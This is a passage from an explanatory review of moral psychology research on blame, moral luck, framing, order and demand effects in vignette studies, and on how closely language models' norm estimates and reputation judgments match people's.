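| Reasons, if she meant to | She is jealous of her partner's work | Her partner is about to stab someone |
| Duty, if she didn't | Jenny is in charge of safety | The teacher has told Jenny to leave safety to him |
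| Ability to prevent, if she didn't | The teacher has just warned her that metal carries heat | The teacher has wrongly told her that this metal stays cool |

A single word can imply several factors at once. Malle and colleagues point out that "he forgot his wife's birthday" implies both that the man didn't do it on purpose and that he had a duty to remember. A researcher who wants to vary intention alone has to avoid such words.

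Malle and colleagues tested the order of the steps by telling participants about a bad event and letting them ask for more information. Participants who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about its cause. Those who knew that a person had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional asked about the person's reasons. In another version, participants accepted or declined offers of information, and they showed the same preferences even when they had only two seconds to respond.

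Another experiment tested whether intentional and unintentional acts lead people to ask different questions. Participants read, for example, that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident, and rated his blame. They then learned either that Eric could have prevented it or that he had a reason. They took longer to revise their rating after hearing a reason, as the model predicts, because they first had to change their minds about whether he meant to do it.

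There is less evidence about duty, because most vignettes describe people who obviously had one. Critics also doubt that the process runs in one direction. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other repeatedly. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, goes further and proposes that people react to a harmful event with immediate approval or disapproval, then tend to review the evidence in favour of blaming whoever they disapprove of.

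### Four versions of one vignette

The most common design in this field varies whether the agent intends harm and whether harm occurs. With Jenny, it could look like this:

> Jenny and her partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. [Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, and thinks the heat will do so. / Jenny only wants to join the metal, and thinks her partner will be safe.] She welds a piece that her partner is holding. [The heat burns her partner's hand. / Her partner happens to let go and is unharmed.]

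Choosing one option from each bracket gives four versions. The theories predict the following ratings.

| Theory and rating | Nothing intended, no harm | Accident | Failed attempt | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attribution theory, blame | None | Little | None | High |
| Cushman, wrongness | Low | Low | High | High |
| Cushman, blame | Low | Higher | High | Highest |
| Path model, wrongness | Low | Low | High | High, unless justified |
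| Path model, blame | None | Depends on duty and ability to prevent | High | Highest, unless justified |
| Alicke, blame | Low | Higher, because the outcome is bad | High | Highest |

Attribution theory is an older body of work on how people explain behaviour. Its usual form holds that people first look for a harm that the agent caused, so it predicts no blame for a failed attempt. The other three theories predict nearly the same order of blame, and Malle reports this order from several experiments: the harmless version gets the least blame, followed by the accident, the failed attempt and intended harm.

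The four versions therefore can't distinguish between these three theories. A researcher would need to add a factor, such as whether Jenny could have known that the metal would get hot. If she could not, the path model predicts no blame for the accident. Alicke's and Cushman's theories both predict that some blame will remain, Alicke's because people dislike the outcome and Cushman's because Jenny caused the burn.

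### Why blame follows outcomes

Cushman varied what Jenny wanted separately from what she believed, which gave the eight versions of each story described earlier. In the first three experiments, 1,120 people answered online, 160 for each type of probe in each experiment. Each person rated eight vignettes, one from each setting. Cushman excluded anyone who answered a question in under four seconds.

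The outcome explained 22% of the variation in blame ratings and 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings. The two ratings differed most for failed attempts, where respondents lowered their blame ratings much more than their wrongness ratings because nobody was hurt. They still assigned a lot of blame for failed attempts, which contradicts attribution theory. Intention and outcome each added to blame more or less independently.

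Jenny's wish to cause harm also mattered far less than what she believed, explaining 21% of the variation in judgments of wrongness and 13% in judgments of blame. Cushman finds this intuitive, because serving a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you don't want to hurt the guest, whereas hoping that an ordinary cake is poisonous is not wrong.

These percentages are easy to misread because Cushman averaged at least ten people's ratings of each vignette before comparing versions of the same story. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of the outcome correlated with blame at only 0.17, which means severity accounted for about 3% of the variation in blame (0.17 squared). So the outcome can clearly affect average blame and still be a poor predictor of how much blame a particular person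 will give.

Cushman attributes the difference between the ratings to two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider what the agent believed and wanted. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment draw on both.

Cushman tested an odd prediction of this theory in a third experiment. In the scenario, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burnt anyway. If people look for the cause of the burn, they will find that it wasn't Jenny, and they may never consider her intentions. If she was trying to burn her partner, they should then blame her less than if the partner had escaped unharmed.

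Respondents blamed Jenny much less. Whether she caused the burn explained 56% of the variation in blame, and the share explained by her belief fell from 50% to 25%. Wrongness ratings fell only slightly and depended on her belief as much as before. If the second source of harm had distracted people from Jenny, or used up a limited supply of condemnation, wrongness ratings should have fallen as much as blame.

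Malle offers a simpler explanation for why outcomes affect blame more than wrongness. Researchers usually ask how wrong the agent's *behaviour* was but how much blame the *agent* deserves, and the blame question lets respondents consider everything that happened. He considers this difference in wording appropriate because it matches how people use the words. A large corpus of American English contained no instances of "How wrong was what happened?" He also suggests that blame serves to make people more careful, so it has to cover accidents as well as deliberate acts.

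### Is moral luck a mistake?

It can seem unfair to blame Jenny more only because her partner was slow to let go, which is another case of moral luck. Whether luck affects how much people blame someone depends partly on how researchers ask them.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery describe two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's is unharmed. When 196 people each read about only one mother, they judged Anna more harshly. When another 95 read about both, the great majority gave the two mothers the same ratings of wrongness, blame and permissibility.

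Most people therefore don't seem to endorse blaming Anna more, but those who read only her story still do. Kneer and Machery found that judgments of negligence explain this. People who read that the boy drowned think drowning was more likely, so they think Anna should have seen the danger.

This inference could be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about the child. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a respondent thinks half of all toddlers stay where they are told and have a 0.1% chance of drowning in this situation, while the other half wander and have a 5% chance. Before hearing the outcome, the respondent should put the risk at about 2.6%. After learning that Anna's son drowned, the respondent should be 98% sure that he was a wanderer and, without any bias, put the risk at about 4.9%.

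Negligence depends on what Anna could have known when she left the room, and she did not know that her son would drown, so his death doesn't show that she was more negligent than Beth. Kneer and Machery make this point and note that criminal law also judges negligence by the risk at the time of the act. A respondent could reply that a mother ought to know whether her son wanders. The vignette doesn't include that information, so respondents have to decide for themselves.

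Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, argue that the effect of outcomes on blame is an error caused by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In their first experiment, 169 people read about a farmer who houses fruit pickers near a river and spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, an unforeseen storm floods the houses and kills three people. Participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, thought the farmer had less reason to feel safe, and blamed her more. After the researchers controlled for perceived negligence and for how likely a flood should have seemed to the farmer, the outcome had no reliable effect of its own on blame.

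They give two kinds of evidence that this is a bias: the effect shrinks when people see both outcomes, and it shrinks most when an expert in the story states how likely the harm was. However, both results are also consistent with people reasonably inferring risk and carelessness from the outcome. An expert's estimate removes the need to infer the risk, and reading two otherwise identical stories makes it obvious that both agents took the same care. Malle and colleagues argue that in everyday life worse outcomes do tend to come from greater carelessness, so the inference is a sensible rule. The experiments show fairly well that beliefs about negligence account for most of the effect on blame, but they provide weaker evidence about whether people should hold those beliefs.

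Alicke's idea that people want to blame someone has weaker support. In experiments by Alicke and others, respondents read about a homeowner who shoots a man he takes for a burglar. They blamed the homeowner more if the man turned out to be his daughter's boyfriend than if the man was a burglar with a long criminal record. Some of these studies had a control group that never learned who the man was. Malle and colleagues note that people who read about the boyfriend did not blame the homeowner reliably more than this group did, while those who read about the burglar blamed him less. A wish to blame someone would have produced the opposite pattern.

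Nobes and Panagiotaki (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, varied negligence in a similar story by giving the homeowner either a bat or a gun. They too attribute the outcome's effect on judgments of blame and wrongness mainly to perceived negligence.

People judge punishment differently from blame. In *They should have known better*, a study of judgments about a driver, most participants assigned severe punishment only if the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. Kneer and Skoczeń also found that beliefs about risk and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment. Cushman had grouped punishment with blame because outcomes affected both about equally. The later results suggest that researchers should not substitute one for the other, and they weaken the case for using punishment ratings to confirm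 blame ratings.

### Building a standard set of vignettes

When research teams each write their own stories, their results may differ only because the stories do. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, were meant to give researchers a common set. They draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. Each of the 132 vignettes is meant to describe a violation of only one foundation, except for a control group that describes acts that are odd but not immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

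The developers wrote every vignette as a single, easy-to-read sentence of 14 to 17 words beginning "You see". They did this partly for brain-imaging studies, in which a longer or more complicated sentence could itself change brain activity. They also tried to limit each vignette to one moral foundation. For example, the fairness vignettes describe cheating and free riding, but not within close-knit groups, where respondents might object to the disloyalty instead.

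The developers then tested whether readers saw the violations as intended. About 30 people rated each vignette on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong" and chose the main reason it was wrong from a list. The developers kept a vignette only if at least 60% chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others. Over three rounds of testing, they rewrote or dropped the vignettes that failed. With 30 raters, 60% is only 18 people, so chance could have determined whether a vignette near the cut-off was kept.

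A second test with 510 new people, 94 of whom failed attention checks, used factor analysis, which finds groups of vignettes whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents. If fairness is a distinct concern, people who are unusually strict about one fairness violation should be strict about the others too.

Most of the expected groups appeared, but not every vignette fell into the expected one. Four of the 17 fairness vignettes were linked to authority, three of them about children or students deceiving an adult in charge. Care split into emotional harm and physical harm, and the liberty group contained mainly cases of husbands, boyfriends or parents controlling women or children. Ninety vignettes passed both tests. So people can agree on why an act is wrong even if their ratings of it don't follow the pattern that the label predicts.

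The violations also differ in severity across foundations. On a scale from 0 to 4, the loyalty violations averaged 2.0 and the sanctity violations 2.8. If people condemn the sanctity violations more harshly, the reason may therefore be only that the ones in this set are worse.

The set measures how wrong people find an act, and it does not systematically vary the factors that matter for blame. A set for blame would need versions of each story that differ in cause, intention, reasons, duty and ability to prevent the harm. Its developers would also have to check that changing one factor does not change how people see another. Cushman concedes that this may have happened with the welding story, since respondents who were told only what Jenny believed could have guessed what she wanted.

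### Choosing a scale

The midpoint of Cushman's blame scale was "Some". Respondents may disagree about how much blame that is, and may take it to mean less after reading about a murder than after reading about a burnt hand. In a fourth experiment, Cushman replaced such labels with prison terms: none, 6 months, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years, and life.

Respondents read about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a fatal allergy to them, and then chose a prison sentence for the runner. In one version the rival is unharmed. In the other he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. Two hundred people read each version, and overall the prison sentences did not reliably differ between the two. But 34.5% gave no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when he was unharmed. In a second sample the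 figures were 45% and 16%. Among people who gave any prison time, its length did not reliably differ between the versions.

Some people let the runner off entirely and the rest did not change their view, but an average would have suggested that everyone became a little more lenient. The full spread of answers is therefore worth examining. Prison terms are also poorly suited to averaging, because the step from 16 to 32 years is 32 times as long as the step from 6 months to a year. They also measure punishment, which can differ from blame.

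A blame scale that starts at "no blame" cannot record approval, so respondents who approve of an act look the same as those who don't care. The Nottingham study detected mild approval of B for free riding on another free rider only because its scale had two sides. The midpoint of a two-sided scale is ambiguous, however. A zero could mean that the respondent thinks the act has no moral importance, thinks the good and bad cancel out, or isn't sure.

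A rating of "no blame" is ambiguous too. On the path model, Jenny could get this rating because she didn't cause the burn, had a good reason, or couldn't have prevented it. Researchers can find out which explanation applies by also asking about cause, intention and negligence, as Kneer and Skoczeń did for negligence.

When a vignette has several agents, researchers also have to choose whether to ask for a separate blame rating for each or have respondents divide 100 points among them. Suppose that both Jenny and her teacher could have prevented the burn. Someone who would rate both at 6 out of 7 and someone who would rate both at 2 will each divide the points 50–50, so the division doesn't show how much they blame either one.

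Dividing a fixed number of points also forces blame for one person to fall whenever blame for another rises. This matters most when one of them is the victim. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) discusses victim blaming as a possible exception to standard models of blame. With a fixed total, any points respondents gave the victim would lower the attacker's score, even if they thought the attacker fully to blame. Separate ratings avoid this, and researchers can still calculate shares from them.

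## What distorts people's answers?

Two people with the same opinion of an act can give different answers if one is asked whether to allow it and the other whether to forbid it, or if one has just judged a worse act. To tell whether a language model's moral judgments are unusually easy to sway, researchers first need to know how much the same changes in wording and order sway people.

### The wording of the question

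People answer differently when asked whether to allow something than when asked whether to forbid it, even though in formal logic an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden. In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and asked others whether it should forbid them. According to Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, 62% opposed allowing the speeches, but only 46% favoured forbidding them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives the figures as 75% and 54%, probably because it leaves out people with no opinion.

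Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap to indifferent people, who answer no to both questions because they don't want to ban the speeches or endorse them. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. If it also holds for Rugg's respondents, 54% of those with an opinion would forbid the speeches, 25% would allow them, and 21% would do neither.

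Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, pooled all the experiments since 1940 that compared questions using "forbid" with questions using "allow". The wording had quite a large effect on average, but the effect varied hugely, partly with the complexity of the issue. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, studied the effect with questions about medical and ethical issues, so it is likely to matter for moral vignettes too. A researcher who asks whether an act is permissible may find more opposition to it than one who asks whether it is forbidden. Because the effect varies so much, subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct for it. It is safer to give each wording to a random half of the respondents and report both results, or to offer an answer for people who would neither forbid the act nor endorse it.

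Adding a single approving word to a question can also change people's answers. In a 1974 survey, 65.8% of Americans said that someone who wanted to speak against churches and religion should be allowed to. When the question mentioned "the freedom to speak", 71.7% agreed. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The word "freedom" raised approval in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. Silber and colleagues conclude that the word has this effect only where people particularly value freedom, although they judged this partly from national anthems, which are a rough guide. The same wording may therefore bias answers in some countries but not in others.

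Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses has a larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A saves 200 for certain. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some respondents read how many people would be saved under each program, and others read how many would die, which for Program A was 600. A second scenario offered the same kind of choice after a nuclear accident.

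The table shows how many respondents chose the gamble in the first scenario they read.

| Respondents | Options describe lives saved | Options describe deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Others with graduate degrees | 43% | 83% |

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this pattern could be rational. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the certain option is more attractive in that version. But the same reading should have affected their answers to the second scenario just as strongly. Those answers instead moved towards what people chose under the opposite description, as if the first scenario were still influencing respondents.

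Klein and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found a pooled effect of 0.60 standard deviations, about half the size of the effect in the original 1981 experiment. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) A vignette can avoid the problem by stating both how many people live and how many die.

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Their 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance to resist this effect. All participants judged Switch, the usual trolley dilemma with a runaway boxcar instead of a train. They also judged either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor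 under the victim. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

Respondents who saw Switch first gave it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side of the midpoint. Those who had just judged Push or Drop gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People seem to match their rating of Switch to the one they just gave the other case, while most condemn Push in either order. As a result, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second.

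Half the respondents were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion about them. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave both cases the same rating was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That group is too small to show that ethicists are more susceptible than other philosophers, but there is no sign that their training protects them.

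An earlier question can change people's answers without introducing error. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but the figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The first question probably reminded them to treat both sides alike, and some of them might say this improved their answer. The effect was smaller when Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with countries such as North Korea, averaging 0.30 standard deviations and statistically reliable in only 36% of the samples.

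Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomising the order of the vignettes and separately analysing each person's answer to the first one. Giving each person only one vignette removes order effects, but it takes more respondents and prevents people from making comparisons they might consider relevant, such as between two equally careless mothers when only one loses her child.

### Agreeing, and wanting to look good

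Some people tend to agree with any statement a questionnaire presents. Suppose that 10 out of 100 respondents do this, and the other 90 are evenly divided over whether an act is wrong or acceptable. Then 55 people will agree that the act is wrong, and 55 will agree that it is acceptable. The two figures add up to 110, and the excess over 100 is the number of people who agree with everything.

The same sum for Rugg's study is only 79, because 54% of those with an opinion would forbid the speeches and 25% would allow them. Any tendency to agree was therefore weaker than people's reluctance to say yes to either proposal. So yes/no questions don't always inflate the yes answers.

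Researchers often word half the statements positively and half negatively, so that the bias toward agreeing cancels out. In the example, 55% think the act wrong by one wording and 45% by the other, and the average is the correct 50%. But reversing a statement can also change how people answer. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, asked people to rate how readable texts were. People were more likely to disagree with a negative question than to agree with a positive one, so texts got better ratings when the question was negative. Both wordings gave reliable answers, as did questions that named both ends of the scale. A scale from "not at all wrong" to "very wrong" leaves less room for the bias toward agreeing, although "How wrong was it?" still implies that the act was wrong to some degree.

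Respondents may also choose the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call socially desirable answering. People have less to hide when they judge a stranger in a vignette than when they answer questions about their own behaviour, but they can still try to make a good impression by holding the stranger to high standards.

To test whether people are generous partly for show, economists have made choices in the dictator game anonymous even to the experimenter and checked whether people then give less. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) cites two studies in which anonymity affected how generously people behaved and one in which it made little difference. It also mentions the economist George Loewenstein's suggestion that people may react to the anonymity procedure itself because they guess what it is for. The size of the bias is therefore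 uncertain even in this well-studied game, but making a questionnaire anonymous is an easy precaution.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may try to guess what a study is meant to show and act accordingly, which is called an experimenter demand effect. Randomly assigning people to different versions doesn't prevent it, because participants can guess the aim from the version they see. In an example from de Quidt and colleagues, a dictator would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the game. If the recipient knows, the dictator guesses that the experimenter hopes for generosity and gives $5. If the recipient doesn't know, the dictator guesses that the experimenter expects selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment shows a $5 effect when the true effect is zero.

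Their method is to create such hints on purpose and measure what they do. Some participants learn that the researchers expect a high answer, and others that they expect a low one. As long as these signals are stronger than any hints already in the study, the answer people would give without hints must lie between the two averages. The same reasoning gives limits for the difference between two versions of a vignette:

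lowest difference = (version 1, low signal) − (version 2, high signal)

highest difference = (version 1, high signal) − (version 2, low signal)

Suppose that when Jenny's partner is burnt, people give her 3.9 points of blame after the low signal and 4.1 after the high one. When her partner is unharmed, they give her 2.9 and 3.1. The burn then adds between 0.8 points (3.9 − 3.1) and 1.2 points (4.1 − 2.9), so a demand effect could change the estimate but couldn't account for all of it.

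De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 participants. For the weak signal, the researchers told participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. Answers under the high and low versions differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference could have been due to chance. For the strong signal, the researchers told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, and the average difference rose to about 0.6 standard deviations.

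In a task where people pressed keys for ten minutes, the estimated effect of payment on effort ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the weak signals. With the strong signals it ranged from 0.23 to 1.21, which still excluded zero. The method would fail if many people did the opposite of what the researchers wanted, but when the same people played with and without a strong signal, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% moved the other way.

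None of the 11 tasks asked for a moral rating. The weak signals had the most influence in the dictator game and on players who responded to another player's offer or trust, where fairness matters. Participants also lose nothing by changing a blame rating. The average effect of 0.13 may therefore be too low an estimate for moral vignettes. But de Quidt and colleagues point to vignette studies of free speech and news consumption by Mummolo and Peterson, in which similar weak signals had only modest effects. Ordinary hints about the hypothesis probably matter less than whether the vignette is worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. An outright request matters much more than a hint, and it is the closer human comparison for a language model whose user has made a preference clear.

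### From judgments to conduct

Even an undistorted judgment may not show what a person would do. In studies of moral dilemmas, people's answers to "Would you perform the described action?" follow a different pattern from their answers about whether the action is permissible. Malle cites virtual-reality experiments that support the same distinction. Judgments also depend on who performs the action. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that both philosophers and other people judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves, but the two groups shifted in opposite directions.

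Comparisons with real choices have had mixed results. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared survey answers with the results of referendums in which some Swiss municipalities had decided whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters had received a short official description of each applicant. The researchers gave survey respondents similar descriptions of hypothetical applicants and found that largely the same characteristics affected support. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the effects of the characteristics were on average within about two percentage points of those in the real votes.

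In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues ran a real version of the trolley dilemma with mice. Participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect the shock to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it. Participants' answers to written dilemmas also did not predict what they did with the mice.

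These results are compatible because the Swiss study tested which characteristics influence a population's choices, while the mouse study also tested whether an individual's answers predict their behaviour. The Swiss survey also closely resembled the real decision, since both involved reading a short description and giving a verdict, whereas reading about a trolley is much less like facing live animals. Vignettes can therefore support claims about which considerations matter to people on average, especially when the real decision also rests on a written description, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a particular respondent will do in an emergency.

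### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

Philosophers often treat intuitive judgments of cases as evidence for or against moral theories. Critics such as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong object that a judgment is poor evidence if it depends on the order of the cases or the choice of a verb, since neither affects whether an act is wrong. One response was that trained philosophers would be immune to these effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, describes how Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results counted against this "expertise defense" and were confirmed by later studies.

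Another reply is that most people's judgments don't change with the wording. When researchers randomly divide people between two wordings, the gap between the groups is the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the wording. The true share could be higher, because people who change in opposite directions cancel each other out. The minimum is about 6% for adding "freedom" to the question about speeches and 21% for replacing "allow" with "forbid", so most people may well have given the same answer either way. Among philosophers choosing between the two programs, the share is at least 47%, so the reply is barely true of them, if at all.

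The effects also depend on the case. When the order changed, the average verdict on Switch crossed the midpoint of the scale, whereas Push stayed clearly on the bad side. Comparisons between cases were even more stable, with only 2% of respondents rating Switch as worse than the Push or Drop case they had seen. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people's moral choices are transitive, meaning that someone who judges A worse than B and B worse than C will judge A worse than C. Such an ordering would be hard to explain if intuitions depended only on the wording.

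There is weaker evidence that the order of cases also affects which general principles people accept. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

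The critics are therefore right about close cases, where a single rating is a poor guide to a person's settled view, but the evidence doesn't justify distrusting every moral intuition. A language model that moves its rating of Switch by one point after reading Push is behaving much as moral philosophers do. If it rated Switch as worse than Push, it would differ from nearly everyone in the study.

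## How closely do language models' ratings match people's?

Researchers can ask a language model for its own verdict on a case, or ask it to predict people's verdicts. A model can do well at one task and badly at the other, so researchers who claim that models "match" people need to specify which task the models performed.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well language models could predict people's average ratings. Their survey combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a church and a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May and August 2025, the researchers asked four models to estimate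 the average rating of every combination to two decimals. Each model answered five times, and they averaged its answers.

The measure of accuracy was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a set of ratings and the group's average ratings. It was calculated for each model and each of the 555 participants.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants it outperformed | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
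|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's estimates correlated best with the human averages, explaining 91% of their variation compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, but they were further off on average than GPT-4.5's. Correlation only measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that rated every case exactly one point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

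The percentiles are less impressive than they sound, because the participants were not trying to predict the average. Suppose half of them rate whistling on a bus 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant is two points off. A model that answers 5 has no error, although nobody chose 5. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is already estimating a shared norm. That is partly true, but personal judgments and social norms can differ. The researchers agree that future tests should give people and models the same task.

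A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), had 320 people estimate the average ratings of the same 555 combinations, and the six models it tested still clearly beat the average person. People often answered as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average. Averaging many people's estimates greatly improved accuracy, because different people's errors cancel out, but averaging the models' estimates helped little. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

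Averaging models' ratings reduces error only slightly because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In the first study, when one model rated a behaviour too high, the others tended to as well, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. If the errors are equally large and correlate at 0.49, the average correlation, then averaging four models removes only about a fifth of the typical error, and averaging any number of them can't remove more than 30%. Averaging 100 people with independent errors would remove 90%.

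Some of the shared errors are easy to understand. Participants rated reading in church about 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and two of the other three models' estimates were also too low. All four models estimated below 2 for mumbling at the movies, while people rated it 4.0. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models did not account for mumbling being the polite way to talk in a cinema.

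None of this shows that the models endorse the norms they predict. Just as anthropologists can describe customs they don't share, a model could correctly estimate that Americans disapprove of crying on a bus but answer, when asked for its own view, that there is nothing wrong with it.

### Judging people who help and people who refuse

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked models for their own verdicts. They gave 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 43,200 short cases in which one person either helps another, for example with money or food, or refuses. The recipient gains more from help than the helper gives up. Each case gives the recipient a good or bad reputation, and the model must label the person who helped or refused as good or bad.

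This gives four basic cases, and the model's reputation rule consists of the share of "good" labels in each. Such rules matter for indirect reciprocity, in which people help others partly to earn a reputation that will get them help later. The table shows four rules that theorists have studied and the average level of cooperation (from 0 to 1) that each produced in a simulation by Pires and colleagues.

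| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation. Suppose Carl has one because he refused to help a good neighbour. He now asks Dana for help, and she refuses because she helps only people with good reputations.

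- Under image scoring, Dana now has a bad reputation too, so people like her will refuse to help her. Turning away free riders is costly, and fewer people will do it.
- Under shunning, Dana would have got a bad reputation even if she had helped Carl. Bad reputations spread until hardly anyone qualifies for help.
- Under simple standing, Dana keeps her good reputation, but so does anyone who helps Carl. People who help everybody can therefore become common, and free riders can live off them.
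- Under stern judging, Dana keeps her good reputation and would have lost it by helping Carl. Free riders get no help, and the people who refuse them don't suffer for it.

The simulation had 100 players. Each player always helped, never helped, or helped only those with good reputations, and tended to copy whichever strategy earned most. Help was worth five times what the helper gave up, and players occasionally made mistakes.

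All the models except Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, approved of helping good people and condemned refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad people but differed on whether refusing them was acceptable, which put them between image scoring and simple standing, with cooperation between 0.5 and 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing.

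The ranking of the rules depends on everyone agreeing about who is good. When players in the simulation kept their opinions private, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule fell almost to zero. Someone who thinks Carl is good will condemn Dana for refusing him, while someone who thinks he is bad will approve, so each disagreement causes more. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, sustained more cooperation because observers can judge Dana without knowing anything about Carl. When the researchers told some models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring, which is a sensible choice if opinions are private but a mediocre one if they are shared.

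Pires and colleagues did not ask people to judge the cases, so their results don't show whether the models judge as people do. The Nottingham study of free riders allows a rough comparison. The students in that study mildly approved of a person for knowingly free riding on someone who had contributed nothing, which fits simple standing or stern judging but not image scoring. A model that condemns every refusal is therefore probably stricter than those students.

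Later models may be no closer to people's ratings. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge players in a three-person public goods game, 50 times per case. They called the two moves X and Y to keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" from influencing the answers. Both models approved of contributing and condemned not contributing in almost every case, regardless of the other players' reputations.

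In Wei and colleagues' mathematical model, the rules that best withstand free riders have a player with a good reputation contribute only if both other players have good reputations too. When the prompt explained that not contributing can sometimes be justified, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more willing to approve of it if both other players had bad reputations, but they seldom approved if only one did. The researchers consider this too forgiving. Many people might also object to a player who stops contributing to a mixed group, because that hurts its good member as well, but this study didn't ask people either.

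### Blaming human and machine drivers

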